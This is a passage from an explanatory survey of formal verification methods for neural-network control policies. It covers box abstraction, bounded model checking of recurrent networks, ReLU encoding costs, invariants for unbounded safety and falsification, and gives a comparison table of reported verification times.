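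The program then computes which boxes can follow which. The true set of next states often has an irregular shape, so the program covers it with whole boxes, which adds some transitions that can't happen. A rule that passes the check is therefore true of the extracted policy, but a failure may be a false alarm. This happened with a pendulum, where the extra transitions broke a rule about the direction of its swing.

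For a car that has to climb a hill, the check covered 1.2 million boxes in 45 minutes. Network size made almost no difference, since the check took 2,567 seconds for two layers of 16 neurons and 2,574 for two layers of 200. The running time depends on how much of the state space the system visits. A platoon of four cars has seven dimensions but needed only 9,721 boxes and 154 seconds. A cart with a rotating arm has four dimensions, but its check reached the limit of a million boxes, so the guarantee covered only the first 24 time steps. As with Carr and colleagues' controllers, the guarantee applies to the extracted policy, not to the network.

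Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify the network itself, which can be recurrent. They use *bounded model checking*, which looks for violations within a fixed number of steps. Their program encodes the environment and every neuron at every step as linear constraints, and a solver searches for a run that meets all the constraints but breaks the rule. If no such run exists, the rule holds for that number of steps.

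The difficulty comes from the ReLU, a common type of neuron that outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU adds a yes-or-no variable, so a network with 64 of them can add about 640 variables over ten steps, and each variable doubles the number of combinations.

Hosseini and colleagues reduce the work by first calculating a range of possible values for every neuron, which takes a fraction of a second in the easiest cases. If a neuron's input can't be negative, they remove its variable. The ranges alone are often too loose to settle the question. In one small example, a recurrent neuron adds max(0, b − a) and subtracts max(0, a + b) at each step, where a and b lie between 0 and 1, and its output can't fall below 0. The output stays at 0 because the amount subtracted is never smaller than the amount added. But the ranges are calculated as if the two amounts were unrelated,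 so they allow the output to reach 3 after three steps.

On a simulated lunar lander, the program checked whether the craft's tilt would be below a given angle after a given number of steps. The policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units. Checking five steps took about 50 seconds, and checking ten took between 396 and 553 seconds. An earlier method by Hosseini and Lomuscio needed 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for ten steps, and an older one exceeded the 10,000-second limit at six steps. In a task with several agents, the checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

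Proving that a rule holds forever requires more, such as a set of states that contains every starting state and no step can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the policy is safe forever. Hosseini and colleagues used such a set to prove that a policy with two layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, two of the four checks timed out. They also proved that the general problem is undecidable, which means no program can settle every rule about unlimited time for every such system. Their own program sometimes returns "unknown".

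This method uses a nondeterministic model of the environment, which lists what can happen without assigning probabilities. It therefore gives a yes-or-no answer, and a violation that would occur once in a million runs counts as much as one that occurs frequently. Hosseini and colleagues also replace the sines and cosines in the tasks' physics with straight-line pieces, so the proof holds for the approximated environment.

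| Work | What the tool checks | Network | Size of the problem | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and Spieker, *Crazy Climber* | policy that samples its actions, no memory | 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 40,960 states, 270,336 transitions | 1,313 s |
| Gross and Spieker, avoiding moving obstacles | the same | 2 layers of 64 neurons | 15,625 states, 892,165 transitions | 1,325 s |
| *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* | DeepSeek-R1, no memory | 1.5 billion parameters | 17 states, 39 transitions | 15,276 s |
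| Jin and colleagues | finite policy extracted from a network | size has little effect | 1.2 million boxes | about 2,690 s |
| Hosseini and colleagues | recurrent network itself | 2 layers of 32 units | 10 time steps | 396–553 s |

The times come from different computers and different kinds of check, so they indicate only the rough scale. None of these policies was trained with an automaton loss, so it is an open question how often such training produces a policy that passes a model checker. An experiment on a small grid world could answer this with fairly little compute.

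Larger systems remain difficult to verify. Manganaris and colleagues note that many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, while leading robot policies use transformers and diffusion models. Querying the network as a black box avoids this limit but requires a finite model, which they consider unrealistic for most robots.

When verification isn't feasible, an engineer can use *falsification*, a directed search for a run that breaks the rule. It needs fewer assumptions and can find rare violations much faster than random sampling. However, the 3/n bound doesn't apply if the search finds nothing, because the runs it tried were not a random sample of the policy's behaviour. An engineer who wants both should run the search first, fix any violations it finds, and then collect fresh random traces for the bound.
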